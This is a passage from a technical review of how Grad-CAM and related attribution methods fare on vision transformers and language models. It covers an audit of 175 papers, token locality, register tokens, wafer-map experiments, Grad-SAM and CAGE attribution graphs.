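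Attention matrices need different treatment because their entries are shares of attention rather than features. The common approach keeps only the [CLS] row of each matrix, drops the [CLS] token's attention to itself and arranges the other 196 weights in a grid. Each head's grid then serves as one channel. The gradient for an entry measures how much the score would rise if the [CLS] token took more of that patch's value vector. Many authors multiply each attention weight by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first. Wall and colleagues note that this is no longer Grad-CAM in the original sense.

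For the tensors that consist of token vectors, there are also two ways to compute the channel weights. One is Grad-CAM's usual average, taken over the 196 patches. The other is the gradient at the [CLS] token alone:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{\text{cls},k}}$$

Here $F_{\text{cls},k}$ is the value of channel $k$ in the [CLS] vector. The weight measures how that value affects the class score, but it is then applied to the patch vectors to make the map. A patch is bright when its vector has features that would raise the score if they were in the [CLS] vector. The method assumes that a channel has the same meaning in both kinds of token.

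Using [CLS] gradients avoids the blank map at the final layer, but the result is easy to misread as showing what each patch contributed to the prediction. The final patch vectors have no effect on the logit, so replacing all 196 with zeros would not change the prediction. The map shows roughly what the classifier would output if it received each patch vector in place of the [CLS] vector.

*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes a map of this kind, called Token-CAM, which is made by multiplying each final patch vector by the classifier's weights for the class. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig likewise compare vectors from any layer with the directions that represent the classes, to study how a ViT builds its representation of a category. This is a sensible way to find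 out what information a token holds, but it doesn't show whether the model used that information.

### The audit of 175 papers

Wall and colleagues studied which of these choices researchers make and whether they report them. On 17 April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from the open archive of the main computer-vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*, which left about 550 candidates. They checked these by hand and found 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a ViT or a similar model.

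| Basis given for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or earlier work that the paper followed in adapting the method | 26 | 15% |
| Earlier work on such an adaptation, without a statement that the paper used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only pytorch-grad-cam, a code library | 17 | 10% |
| No source | 13 | 7% |

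Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each described a distinct adaptation and the other 13 each followed one of those. Nine of the 13 adaptations appeared in only one paper in the sample. Even with the descriptions, Wall and colleagues could not tell exactly which tensor five of the adaptations used.

The missing details matter because different choices produce different maps. Wall and colleagues ran a ViT-B/16 on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly, and drew the maps for every layer. Some maps were bright on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where many were nearly blank.

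Six tensors with two kinds of weight give 12 maps per layer, and the plain attention weights of the [CLS] token give one more. Over twelve layers, that makes 156 maps of the same prediction. Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible variants at "well over 100". An author who tries several and prints the most convincing one can truthfully write that the paper "uses Grad-CAM". One photograph is enough to show that different versions of "Grad-CAM" can give different results, but not how often the maps disagree or which is most faithful.

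In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmap was only an illustration. Another 23 used it as part of a system, for example to choose which patches to mask, and 17 used it for measurement or evaluation. In those last 40 papers, an unreported choice of tensor could change the main results as well as the heatmap.

The sample leaves out most journals, including the medical ones where heatmaps often support claims about a diagnosis, and covers only the first months of 2026. The researchers counted variants such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM as Grad-CAM, and models such as Swin, which has no [CLS] token, as ViTs. They also had to judge what vague descriptions meant, and some authors may have run a well-defined program without describing it.

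The audit measured how well papers report their method, not whether any heatmap was faithful. Wall and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM on a ViT is underspecified but not impossible. In their introduction they make a stronger claim, that there is a "fundamental mismatch" between the method and the architecture, but their evidence supports the milder one.

### How the adaptations differ

Six of the 13 adaptations use token vectors and seven use attention. The token-based ones differ in what they average. A method for video averages the gradients over all patches in all frames, which gives one weight per channel, as in the original formula. A classifier of lung nodules averages over the 768 or so channels instead, which gives one weight per patch. Its published formula then sums the weighted vectors over all patches. Taken literally, this leaves one number per channel and no positions to plot,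 and Wall and colleagues note that the paper doesn't explain how it gets from there to a heatmap. A third paper, on attacking image classifiers, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient, which is the HiResCAM rule.

The adaptation with the most followers (eight) comes from ALBEF, a model that judges whether an image and a caption belong together. In one part of ALBEF, the words of the caption attend to the patches of the image. The attention matrix there has a row for each word and a column for each patch, so every word can have its own heatmap. ALBEF multiplies the attention by its gradients, then averages over words and heads. After this attention step there is one vector per word and no image grid, so the later tensors in the table above can't be used to make a heatmap.

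*ViT-ReciproCAM* (Byun and Lee, 2023) keeps the token grid but uses no gradients. It takes the normalised tokens that enter the last layer's attention, sets all but the [CLS] token and a 3 × 3 block of patches to zero, and runs the rest of the network. The resulting class probability is the score of the block's central patch, and repeating this for all 196 positions gives the map. Because the scores come from the network's actual outputs, zero or averaged gradients can't affect them.

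The method still involves arbitrary choices, such as whether to keep single patches or blocks and whether to remove the [CLS] token. When Byun and Lee kept single patches, removing the token raised a combined quality score from 59.0 to 67.1 on a base-sized model but lowered it from 58.6 to 48.0 on a small one. With 3 × 3 blocks, removing the token changed the score by less than one point on either model.

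### A vision transformer that averages its patches

The blank map comes from the [CLS] token, which a transformer doesn't need. Imagine a ViT that normalises its final patch vectors, averages them, and gives the average to a linear classifier:

$$y^c = w_c^{\top}\,\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\mathrm{LN}(z_i) + b_c = \sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{w_c^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i)}{196} + b_c$$

This is the CAM formula on a 14 × 14 grid, so the score again divides exactly among positions. The gradient with respect to every normalised patch vector is $w_c/196$, so no gradient is zero (premise 3) and averaging identical gradients loses nothing (premise 2). CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM again give the same map, up to scale. Token-CAM also multiplies $w_c$ by each final patch vector, but here the products are real contributions to the score.

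Swin, for example, averages a final grid of 7 × 7 tokens, so MMClassification suggests using the last normalisation layer of the whole network. Wall and colleagues also describe a test in CLIP-ES, a method for outlining objects with the image-and-text model CLIP. CLIP-ES computed the image's overall vector either from the [CLS] token or by averaging the patch tokens. Averaging gave more complete and accurate outlines, while the [CLS] token gave sharper maps that covered less of the object. Both heatmaps were taken from the same layer, so the difference came from the gradients.

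However, averaging doesn't establish what each position represents. Suppose an image has four patches, with fur only in patch 1, and one channel responds to fur with values of 4, 0, 0 and 0. In the next layer, patches 2, 3 and 4 attend only to patch 1, while patch 1 attends only to patch 2. If the value vectors copy the channel, the residual connection adds what each patch receives to its existing value, and the values become 4, 4, 4 and 4.

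If the classifier's weight for this channel is 1, the score is the average, 4, and each position contributes 1. The map is therefore evenly bright, and its values sum to the score. But with the attention weights held fixed, covering patch 1 would reduce the score to 0, while covering any other patch would not change it. The map correctly shows how much each last-layer position contributes, but it is wrong about which image patches the score depends on.

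The objection that "Grad-CAM doesn't work on transformers" combines two separate problems. The first is zero gradients, which come from one way of building the classifier and disappear with a different final step. The second is that attention itself moves content between positions, and how much this matters depends on what trained models do with it.

### What happened when people tried it

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) tested a form of Grad-CAM that explains why a model chose one class over others by starting the gradient from the class's probability instead of its logit. The method gave good results on a convolutional network. The paper then applied it to a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on photographs of food, using the output of the attention step in one of the later layers as the feature map.

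Most of the maps were "nonsense results" that seemed unrelated to the image. A few looked good, but the researchers had picked the layer for each image, and the layer that worked varied between images. They mainly blame the weak link between a token and its place in the image. That explanation may be right, but they judged the maps by eye and did not report how many failed. They also used the attention output, which shows where content arrived, so their choice of tensor may be part of the problem. A method that combines attention across layers gave them clearer maps on the same model.

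*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder problem. The method uses Grad-CAM's channel weights to choose words that describe what a model responded to, such as "feathered" or "long-necked". It still gave consistent descriptions on Swin, but the paper says the weights can be "less stable" in some transformers and suggests that the mixing of tokens is the cause. Swin averages its tokens instead of using a [CLS] token, so a [CLS] token couldn't cause any instability there. The paper doesn't measure the instability or name the models affected.

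Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, offer a more thorough repair. They give up token vectors and use the [CLS] row of the attention matrix from every head in every layer. Each entry has its own gradient, negative gradients become zero, and the method adds up the products:

$$L^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} F^k_h \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\alpha^{k,c}_h\right)$$

Here $F^k_h$ is the [CLS] row from head $h$ in layer $k$, $\alpha^{k,c}_h$ holds the gradients for that row, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The [CLS] row affects the score in every layer, so its gradients don't vanish. The method also never averages them over positions. In Leem and Seo's tests, it located objects far better than plain Grad-CAM.

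Leem and Seo's fix departs from the model's own calculation in two ways. First, it follows gradients back only through the [CLS] token's residual connections and feed-forward steps, which leaves out any effect that passes through attention in later layers. Second, it replaces the softmax in the feature map with a sigmoid, which squeezes each score separately into the range from 0 to 1, because the softmax can produce a few extreme peaks, often on plain background.

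They justify the swap by assuming that the two functions respond about equally to a small change in a score. But if all 197 scores are zero, the softmax responds only about 2% as strongly as the sigmoid. A constant ratio would not change the finished heatmap, but this ratio varies between patches when attention has peaks, which is when the swap matters most. The smoother map therefore partly reflects a design choice, not just what the model computed.

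Attention-guided CAM also credits the position that the [CLS] token took content from. If an earlier layer had moved that content there from another patch, as in the fur example, the heatmap would still be bright in the wrong place.

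## Whether a token deep in the network still stands for its place in the input

In the fur example, attention copied one patch's content to every position, so a heatmap that was correct for the last layer was wrong for the image. Premise 1 holds only if trained models do little of this copying. A heatmap can be accurate for the image when each vector mostly describes the patch at its own position, so that the vector at position 50 mostly describes patch 50. Better gradients or channel weights can't correct a heatmap built from vectors that mostly describe other patches.

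### What the design allows

The claim that transformers "have no spatial structure" rests partly on the fact that a ViT token can attend to every other token from the first layer, so its receptive field is the whole image. Training doesn't force tokens to stay local either. When the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, the loss doesn't depend on which tokens hold the information about a dog's ear, as long as that information can reach the [CLS] token.

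The reply is that trained models may rarely do what the design permits. Because of the residual connections, each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. After $L$ layers, the vector for patch $i$ is

$$z_i^{(L)} = z_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

where $z_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, which depends only on patch $i$ and its position, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are what attention and the feed-forward network add in layer $l$. The starting vector is still one term of the sum at the top. How much it matters there depends on the size and content of the additions, and only measurements on trained models can settle that.

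For each step of a ViT-B/16, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector on the residual connection by the length of what the step added to it. For patch tokens, the additions were relatively large in the first half of the network and small in the second half. The [CLS] token had the opposite pattern. Patch vectors therefore change most in the early layers and little in the later ones, while the [CLS] token collects most of its content late.

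They also used gradients to measure which pixels affect a central token. In a ViT-B/32, the token's own patch had by far the strongest effect, even in late layers. But when they measured only the attention output, before the residual connection added the token's previous vector, the output in late layers depended on the whole image and the central patch no longer stood out. Eriksson and colleagues took their maps of food photographs from this kind of attention output.

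### Comparing deep tokens with patches

For a more direct test of premise 1, Raghu and colleagues compared final-layer tokens with input patches using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take one token position and one patch position, and record the vectors at both for many images. For each position, make a table of the dot products between every pair of images, which shows which images are alike at that position. Then centre both tables so that their rows and columns average zero. If $K$ and $L$ are the centred tables, CKA is

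$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b} L_{ab}^2}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over the images. The value is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If token 50 still describes patch 50, images with similar content in patch 50 should also have similar vectors at token 50.

In [CLS]-trained ViTs, final-layer tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. In a ResNet, the kind of network Grad-CAM was designed for, a position in the final layer was about equally similar to patches across a broad area. Earlier ResNet layers preserved location better by this measure, but still not as well as the ViTs.

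How closely tokens matched their own patches depended on how the model produced its answer. Raghu and colleagues found a much weaker match in a ViT trained to average its final patch tokens than in one trained with a [CLS] token. They then fitted a simple classifier to single tokens. In the averaging model, one final token did about as well as the average of all of them, while single patch tokens in the [CLS] model did poorly. Training with averaging directly encourages every token to carry information about the class, unlike training with a [CLS] token.

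Averaging a ViT's patch tokens satisfies Grad-CAM's premises 2 and 3, but training the model that way weakens premise 1. Using a [CLS] token instead leaves the patches more local but makes their gradients at the final layer's output zero. A ResNet with pooling has the same problem as the averaging ViT, so weak localisation in the last layer is not unique to transformers.

CKA can show that a token resembles its own patch more than any other patch, but not how much of the token's content came from that patch. Suppose every final token were 20% its own patch and 80% an average over the whole image. The average would be identical at every position, so each token would still match its own patch best.

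### The last layer

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, studied single features instead of whole vectors. They plotted the value of one channel in a layer's feed-forward network at every patch. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, a layer 5 channel that responded to gravel was active on the road but not on the lizard. They found similar maps in deep layers, where a channel often picked out one object or material. The last layer did not show this pattern, and a channel there that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the picture.

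Two experiments tested the last layer of a ViT-B/16 that normally classifies 84.20% of ImageNet images correctly. The first kept the [CLS] token apart from the patches during layers 1 to 11, then inserted a [CLS] vector that was the same for every image and let it attend to the patches only in layer 12. The model still classified 78.61% of the images correctly. One layer of attention is therefore enough for the [CLS] token to collect most of the information it needs, although this doesn't prove that the token collects it that late in the intact model.

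In the second experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier trained on the [CLS] vector to single patch tokens after the last layer, without retraining it. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. The classifier works on patch tokens because the last layer uses the same matrices for every token, so the process that gathers class information into the [CLS] vector also happens at the patches. They conclude that the last layer acts like a learned version of average pooling.

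They say this contradicts Raghu and colleagues, who found localised tokens even in the final block. Part of the conflict comes from the measurements. The two results are compatible, because a token can match its own patch better than other patches and still contain the class of the whole image, as in the example of one part and four parts.

The results for single tokens conflict. Raghu and colleagues found that the final patch tokens of a [CLS] model were poor for classification, while Ghiasi and colleagues found them nearly as good as the [CLS] token. The two groups used different models and classifiers. Raghu and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 trained on JFT-300M, a very large private collection of photographs, and fitted new classifiers to only ten images per class, which may be too few to find information that a fully trained classifier can use. Neither group ran the other's test on its own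 model.

Both papers support the view that patch tokens still represent their own place in the input up to the second-to-last layer, though for single features the evidence is mostly example pictures. This supports the usual remedy, which uses the tokens from before the final mixing. Maps like Token-CAM are less reliable because they use the tokens from after it. If the classifier predicts the right class at three quarters of all patches, such a map will tend to be bright over much of the background too.

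### Patches that store something else

Some patch tokens stop representing their place in the image well before the last layer. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such tokens in DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels. In the largest model, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but about 2.4% had a norm above 150 and were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

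Darcet and colleagues fitted linear models to single tokens to find out what information they contained. The models predicted a token's exact grid position 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for high-norm tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for classifying the whole image. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy with one high-norm token, 17.1% with one ordinary token, and 87.3% with the [CLS] token. The gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 69.0% and 65.8%.

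Darcet and colleagues infer that the model identifies patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on empty sky may therefore mean that the model used this stored information rather than the sky itself. The layer normalisation before attention removes most of the difference in vector length between these tokens and the others, so they need not dominate a Grad-CAM map through size alone. But it doesn't restore the lost information about the patch.

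Their remedy is to train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. One register was enough to remove the high-norm patches, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's features located 55.4% of them on one test set with registers and 35.3% without. With OpenCLIP, which is trained on captioned images, it located 37.1% with registers and 38.8% without, so cleaner features don't always help.

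Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed by intervention that high-norm tokens have little to do with the image patches at their positions. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward network of layer 6 produced the high norms. The researchers copied each neuron's highest value to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen position, and they could arrange several in the shape of a heart. Moving the high values to an extra blank token outside the image cleaned up the attention maps without retraining and left accuracy unchanged. Switching the neurons off without moving their values cut accuracy by about 20%. Accuracy therefore depends on the stored information, but not on its position in the image. Language models have similar tokens,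 called attention sinks.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reassessed these findings across more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model but not all of the generalisations. Darcet and colleagues had linked high-norm tokens in DINOv2 to large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, a classifier trained with labels. They repeated the position test on six models, counting the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each as high-norm. The last two models in the table, Swin and PVT, are transformers with a spatial hierarchy.

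| Model | Exact position, ordinary tokens | Exact position, high-norm tokens | Average miss in patches, ordinary tokens | Average miss if the guess is always the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48% | 7.60% | 0.67 | 14.15 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05% | 19.18% | 1.07 | 14.15 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53% | 7.05% | 4.29 | 5.35 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76% | 8.19% | 3.87 | 5.35 |
| Swin-S | 19.44% | 13.38% | 2.67 | 3.04 |
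| PVT-b2 | 37.84% | 100.00% | 1.21 | 2.65 |

The ordinary tokens matter more for Grad-CAM because they make up 98% of the map. In DINOv2 they contain precise information about position. DINOv2 is trained partly to predict the content of hidden patches, which encourages the model to keep local information in each token. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, which have no such training, positions predicted from ordinary tokens were only somewhat closer to the true position than always guessing the centre. Yet a classifier given one ordinary DeiT3-M token identified the image's class 69.18% of the time, against 81.08% with the [CLS] token. For a model trained with labels, these results favour Ghiasi and colleagues' account of the last layer.

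A token can also fail the position test even though it describes the right region. A convolutional filter gives the same value for a patch of fur wherever the fur is, so its output may describe exactly one place without containing that place's coordinates. Swin's poor score therefore doesn't prove that its tokens describe the wrong regions. Reconstructing a patch's pixels is a closer test of premise 1, and high-norm tokens did worse on it than ordinary ones in every model except Swin-S.

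Registers may not take over everything that high-norm patches contained. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that the features of registers correspond more to objects and concepts, while those of high-norm patches correspond more to structure and texture. Some newer models use registers deliberately. For example, *VGGT-Ω* (2026) gives each picture in a series its own registers and uses them to exchange information between pictures.

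### Object content in background patches

Removing the high-norm tokens doesn't make the other tokens local. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each final patch token by its cosine similarity to the [CLS] vector and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers. For a ResNet, with the pooled vector in place of [CLS], the figure was 68.4%. The older DINO ViT, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3%.

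They then masked patches in the input image and ran the ViT again, which amounts to a deletion test of the similarity map. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first reduced accuracy sharply. The map ranked the patches in nearly the reverse order of their importance to the classifier.

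Shi and colleagues explain this as a larger version of the fur example. The model spreads information about the object into the many background tokens, which then resemble the [CLS] vector although their own pixels contribute little. The similarity could also come partly from a component that all the vectors share, so the similarity doesn't measure how much information moved.

A further experiment supports their explanation. Shi and colleagues trained small ViTs in which some or all layers let tokens attend only within small windows, which limited how far content could travel. With ordinary attention, the highest-scoring patch fell on the object in 50.1% of images, and accuracy was 72.3%. The figures were 52.1% and 71.7% with windows in four layers, and 59.8% and 63.9% with windows in every layer. Long-range attention therefore weakens the link between a token and its place, but it also improves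 accuracy.

These are all measurements of final tokens. They don't show how far the spreading has gone one layer earlier, where software usually applies Grad-CAM.

### Words in a text model

A heatmap over words likewise assumes that the deep vector at a word's position still stands for that word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* by training small models to recover each input token from BERT's vector at the same position in each layer. Tokens largely kept their identity throughout the network, though they became gradually harder to recover with depth.

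They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each deep vector, and found strong mixing. As in images, the two findings are compatible because the small model can recover a word from anything that distinguishes its position from the others, and a modest share of the vector can provide that. A score computed at the position of "bank" in a late layer therefore applies to a vector that still identifies "bank", but much of that vector's content may come from the rest of the sentence.

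### Swin and the wafer maps

Swin can be used to test whether Grad-CAM fails on a ViT because of attention or because a ViT lacks a spatial hierarchy. Swin is a transformer, but its tokens attend only within small square windows. The windows shift between layers so that information can cross their borders, and the model merges neighbouring tokens into a coarser grid after each of the first three stages. If attention itself causes the failure, Grad-CAM should also fail on Swin. If the cause is the missing grid or the [CLS] token, Grad-CAM should work on Swin as it does on a convolutional network, since Swin has neither problem.

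In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested this on semiconductor wafer maps, which show the working and faulty chips on each wafer. Four models learned to sort the maps into eight defect patterns and a class for wafers with no pattern. The researchers trained each model three times and ran the deletion test with deleted pixels set to zero, so a smaller area again means a more faithful heatmap. The average area was 0.211 for a small ViT with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. With Grad-CAM, it was 0.432 for Swin, 0.495 for a ResNet-18 with added attention modules and 0.525 for a DenseNet-121.

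These four figures compare different methods on different models, so they can't show whether the model or the method caused the difference. Further tests on one training run of each model help separate the two effects.

| Model and method | Pixels set to zero | Random order, set to zero | Pixels blurred | RISE on the same model, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
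| ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 | not tested | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Jia and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on the ViT, and it did no better than deleting pixels at random. But they applied it to the last encoder layer, and the example they print is blank, probably because the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero. A blank map gives every pixel the same score, so the order of deletion is arbitrary and the area under the deletion curve should be close to the random one. Jia and colleagues attribute about 42% of rollout's advantage to its use of the model's own attention weights, a share they calculate from this Grad-CAM result. The experiment doesn't show how Grad-CAM would have done one step earlier, at the input to the last layer's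 attention.

Grad-CAM also did little or no better than chance on the other three models, including the two convolutional ones. Low resolution is a plausible reason. The wafer maps measured only 64 × 64 pixels, and Swin's final grid was 2 × 2, so each position covered a quarter of the wafer. A map with four values can't pick out a small cluster of faulty chips, however faithful the values are. The standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shrink an image as much as Swin does. The ViT had a finer grid of 16 × 16, because its patches were 4 × 4 pixels.

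The tiny images also made Swin a weaker test. Its windows covered 4 × 4 tokens, while its token grids shrank from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8, 4 × 4 and 2 × 2 over four stages. From the third stage on, a single window covered the whole grid, so every token could attend to every other, as in a ViT.

RISE, which uses random masks, brought the area down to between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four classifiers. This suggests that each classifier relied on pixels that an explanation method could find. The large gaps in the first comparison therefore came mostly from the explanation methods, not the classifiers.

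Blurring the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero changed the ranking of the native methods. The ResNet now had the smallest area, and the ViT with rollout had one of the two largest. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, and so penalises a map that ranks that cluster first.

Jia and colleagues repeated the zeroing test on larger images, which made it a fairer test of Swin. They used 256 × 256 photographs of industrial products and pretrained models that only had to separate good items from defective ones. Grad-CAM had a smaller, and therefore better, area than RISE for the ResNet (0.413 against 0.886), Swin (0.509 against 0.709) and the DenseNet (0.671 against 0.938). For the ViT, rollout did worse than RISE (0.770 against 0.656). The ViT's maps nevertheless overlapped most with the actual defects,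 so the most plausible maps were again not the most faithful.

Swin behaved like the convolutional networks on these photographs, which fits the view that Grad-CAM depends more on a suitable grid and final step than on convolutions. The support is modest because it comes from one training run per model. Jia and colleagues also report no Grad-CAM result for the ViT on these images, so there is still no comparison that separates the effect of attention from that of the final step. Such a comparison would apply Grad-CAM to a ViT at a layer with non-zero gradients and to a Swin model with a grid of the same size.

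## Language models have no image grid and no single output

Grad-CAM relies on an image grid and a single output. A language model's positions instead form a sequence, and it makes a new prediction from a new last position for every token it writes.

A 7 × 7 map stretched over a photograph can still be useful because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. Words in a sentence often have little to do with the words next to them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". Blending each word's score with its neighbours' would shift some of the score for "keys" to "The" and "to", which have no bearing on the verb. Stretching a coarse map also has no meaning for text, because there are no positions between adjacent tokens to fill in.

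The causal mask also makes tokens' receptive fields grow from one token at the start of the text to the whole text at the end.

### "The capital of France is"

Suppose a language model receives the text "The capital of France is", with one token per word, and predicts "Paris". The logit depends on the final vector at "is" and on no other final vector:

$$y^{\text{Paris}} = w_{\text{Paris}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(z_{\text{is}})$$

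The gradients at the other four words are therefore zero, as they are at the final patch tokens of a ViT. But a ViT's map leaves out the [CLS] token, whereas "is" is part of the text. Multiplying each vector by its gradient, as HiResCAM does, assigns the whole score to "is". This correctly describes the last layer but doesn't explain why the model answered "Paris". Changing "France" to "Italy" should change the prediction to "Rome", while changing "is" to "was" would probably leave it at "Paris".

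Grad-CAM's averaging makes the map harder to interpret. The average gradient over the five positions is one fifth of the gradient at "is", and Grad-CAM applies it to every word's vector. "France" therefore scores highly if its final vector points towards "Paris", even though the actual prediction did not use that vector. A vector pointing that way means that the model would have tended to predict "Paris" straight after "The capital of France".

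One layer earlier, the other words can have non-zero gradients, but only through the last layer's attention from "is" to those words. Suppose 6 of the 8 points in the logit were already in the vector at "is" before the last layer, and the last layer's attention added the other 2 from "France". An attribution at this layer gives 6 to "is" and 2 to "France". If earlier layers had moved those 6 points to "is" from "capital" and "France", the map is wrong in the same way as the fur map. Even the 2 points at "France" may partly belong to "capital", because the vector at "France" can contain information from every word before it.

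Taking the gradient at the input avoids this problem, because the starting vector at "France" contains only that token and its position. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use gradients to measure how each input token affects one logit, the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. In token-removal tests on six language models and two datasets, the versions for the whole distribution and for uncertainty did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. These methods serve Grad-CAM's purpose of showing which parts of the input affect the output, for one predicted token at a time, but they don't use a deep feature map.

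### Grad-SAM

An early adaptation for text used attention matrices instead of token vectors. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, explained BERT classifiers, which produce one answer for a whole text and so avoid the problem of many outputs. Their method multiplies every attention weight by its own gradient, counts negative gradients as zero, and averages over layers and heads:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{lm}_{ij}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{lm}_{ij}}\right)$$

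Here $r_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $L$, $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of layers, heads and tokens. Barkan and colleagues describe $A^{lm}_{ij}$ as the attention that token $i$ receives from token $j$ in head $m$ of layer $l$. But their formula for the matrix, with the usual softmax over each row, would give how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, so anyone who reimplements the method has to check the direction. A word scores highly if other words attend to it and more of that attention would raise the class score.

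The ReLU comes before the multiplication because most attention weights in BERT are close to zero, and many of these have negative gradients. Suppose one weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 2, and a hundred weights of 0.01 each have a gradient of −1. The strong connection contributes 1 and the weak ones contribute −1 in total, so the sum is zero. Removing the negative gradients keeps the strong connection from being cancelled, but it also removes any evidence against the class.

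Barkan and colleagues tested the scores by keeping only the highest-ranked words and masking the rest. On news articles, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.921 with 20% of the words and 0.942 with the full text. On film reviews, it was 0.949 with 30% of the words and 0.957 with the full text. Without the ReLU, the F1 scores fell to 0.778 on news articles and 0.743 on film reviews.

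They also masked the 20% of words that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell. Grad-SAM caused a larger loss than the attention of the [CLS] token on three of the four datasets. On short film-review sentences, for example, the losses were 19.5 and 16.5 points. On the news articles, [CLS] attention did better, with a loss of 17.7 points against 14.0 for Grad-SAM.

### Each generated token is a separate output

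A language model makes hundreds of predictions when it writes a paragraph, and Grad-SAM or a gradient method can explain each one separately. These explanations are hard to combine because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

Suppose a prompt contains two numbers, 3 and 4, and the question of whether their sum is odd or even. The model generates "The sum is 7, so it is odd." The word "odd" depends heavily on "7", which the model also generated. An attribution for "7" might give 0.9 to the numbers in the prompt and 0.1 to the question, while one for "odd" gives 0.1 to the numbers, 0.3 to the question and 0.6 to "7". If we keep only the prompt's scores for "odd", the question seems three times as important as the numbers. If we also divide the 0.6 between the numbers and the question in the proportions found for "7", the numbers get 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9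 = 0.64 and the question gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn this calculation into a method called CAGE. They use any existing attribution method to score the influence of all earlier tokens on each generated one, set negative scores to zero, and rescale each token's incoming scores to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scores, the total influence along all paths is

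$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards in the text. On four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE improved attributions by up to 40% on average over the usual practice of keeping only the prompt scores.

Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of what happens inside the network. It treats influence as linear. It also leaves out words that made an answer less likely, because negative values would cancel or change sign along the paths.

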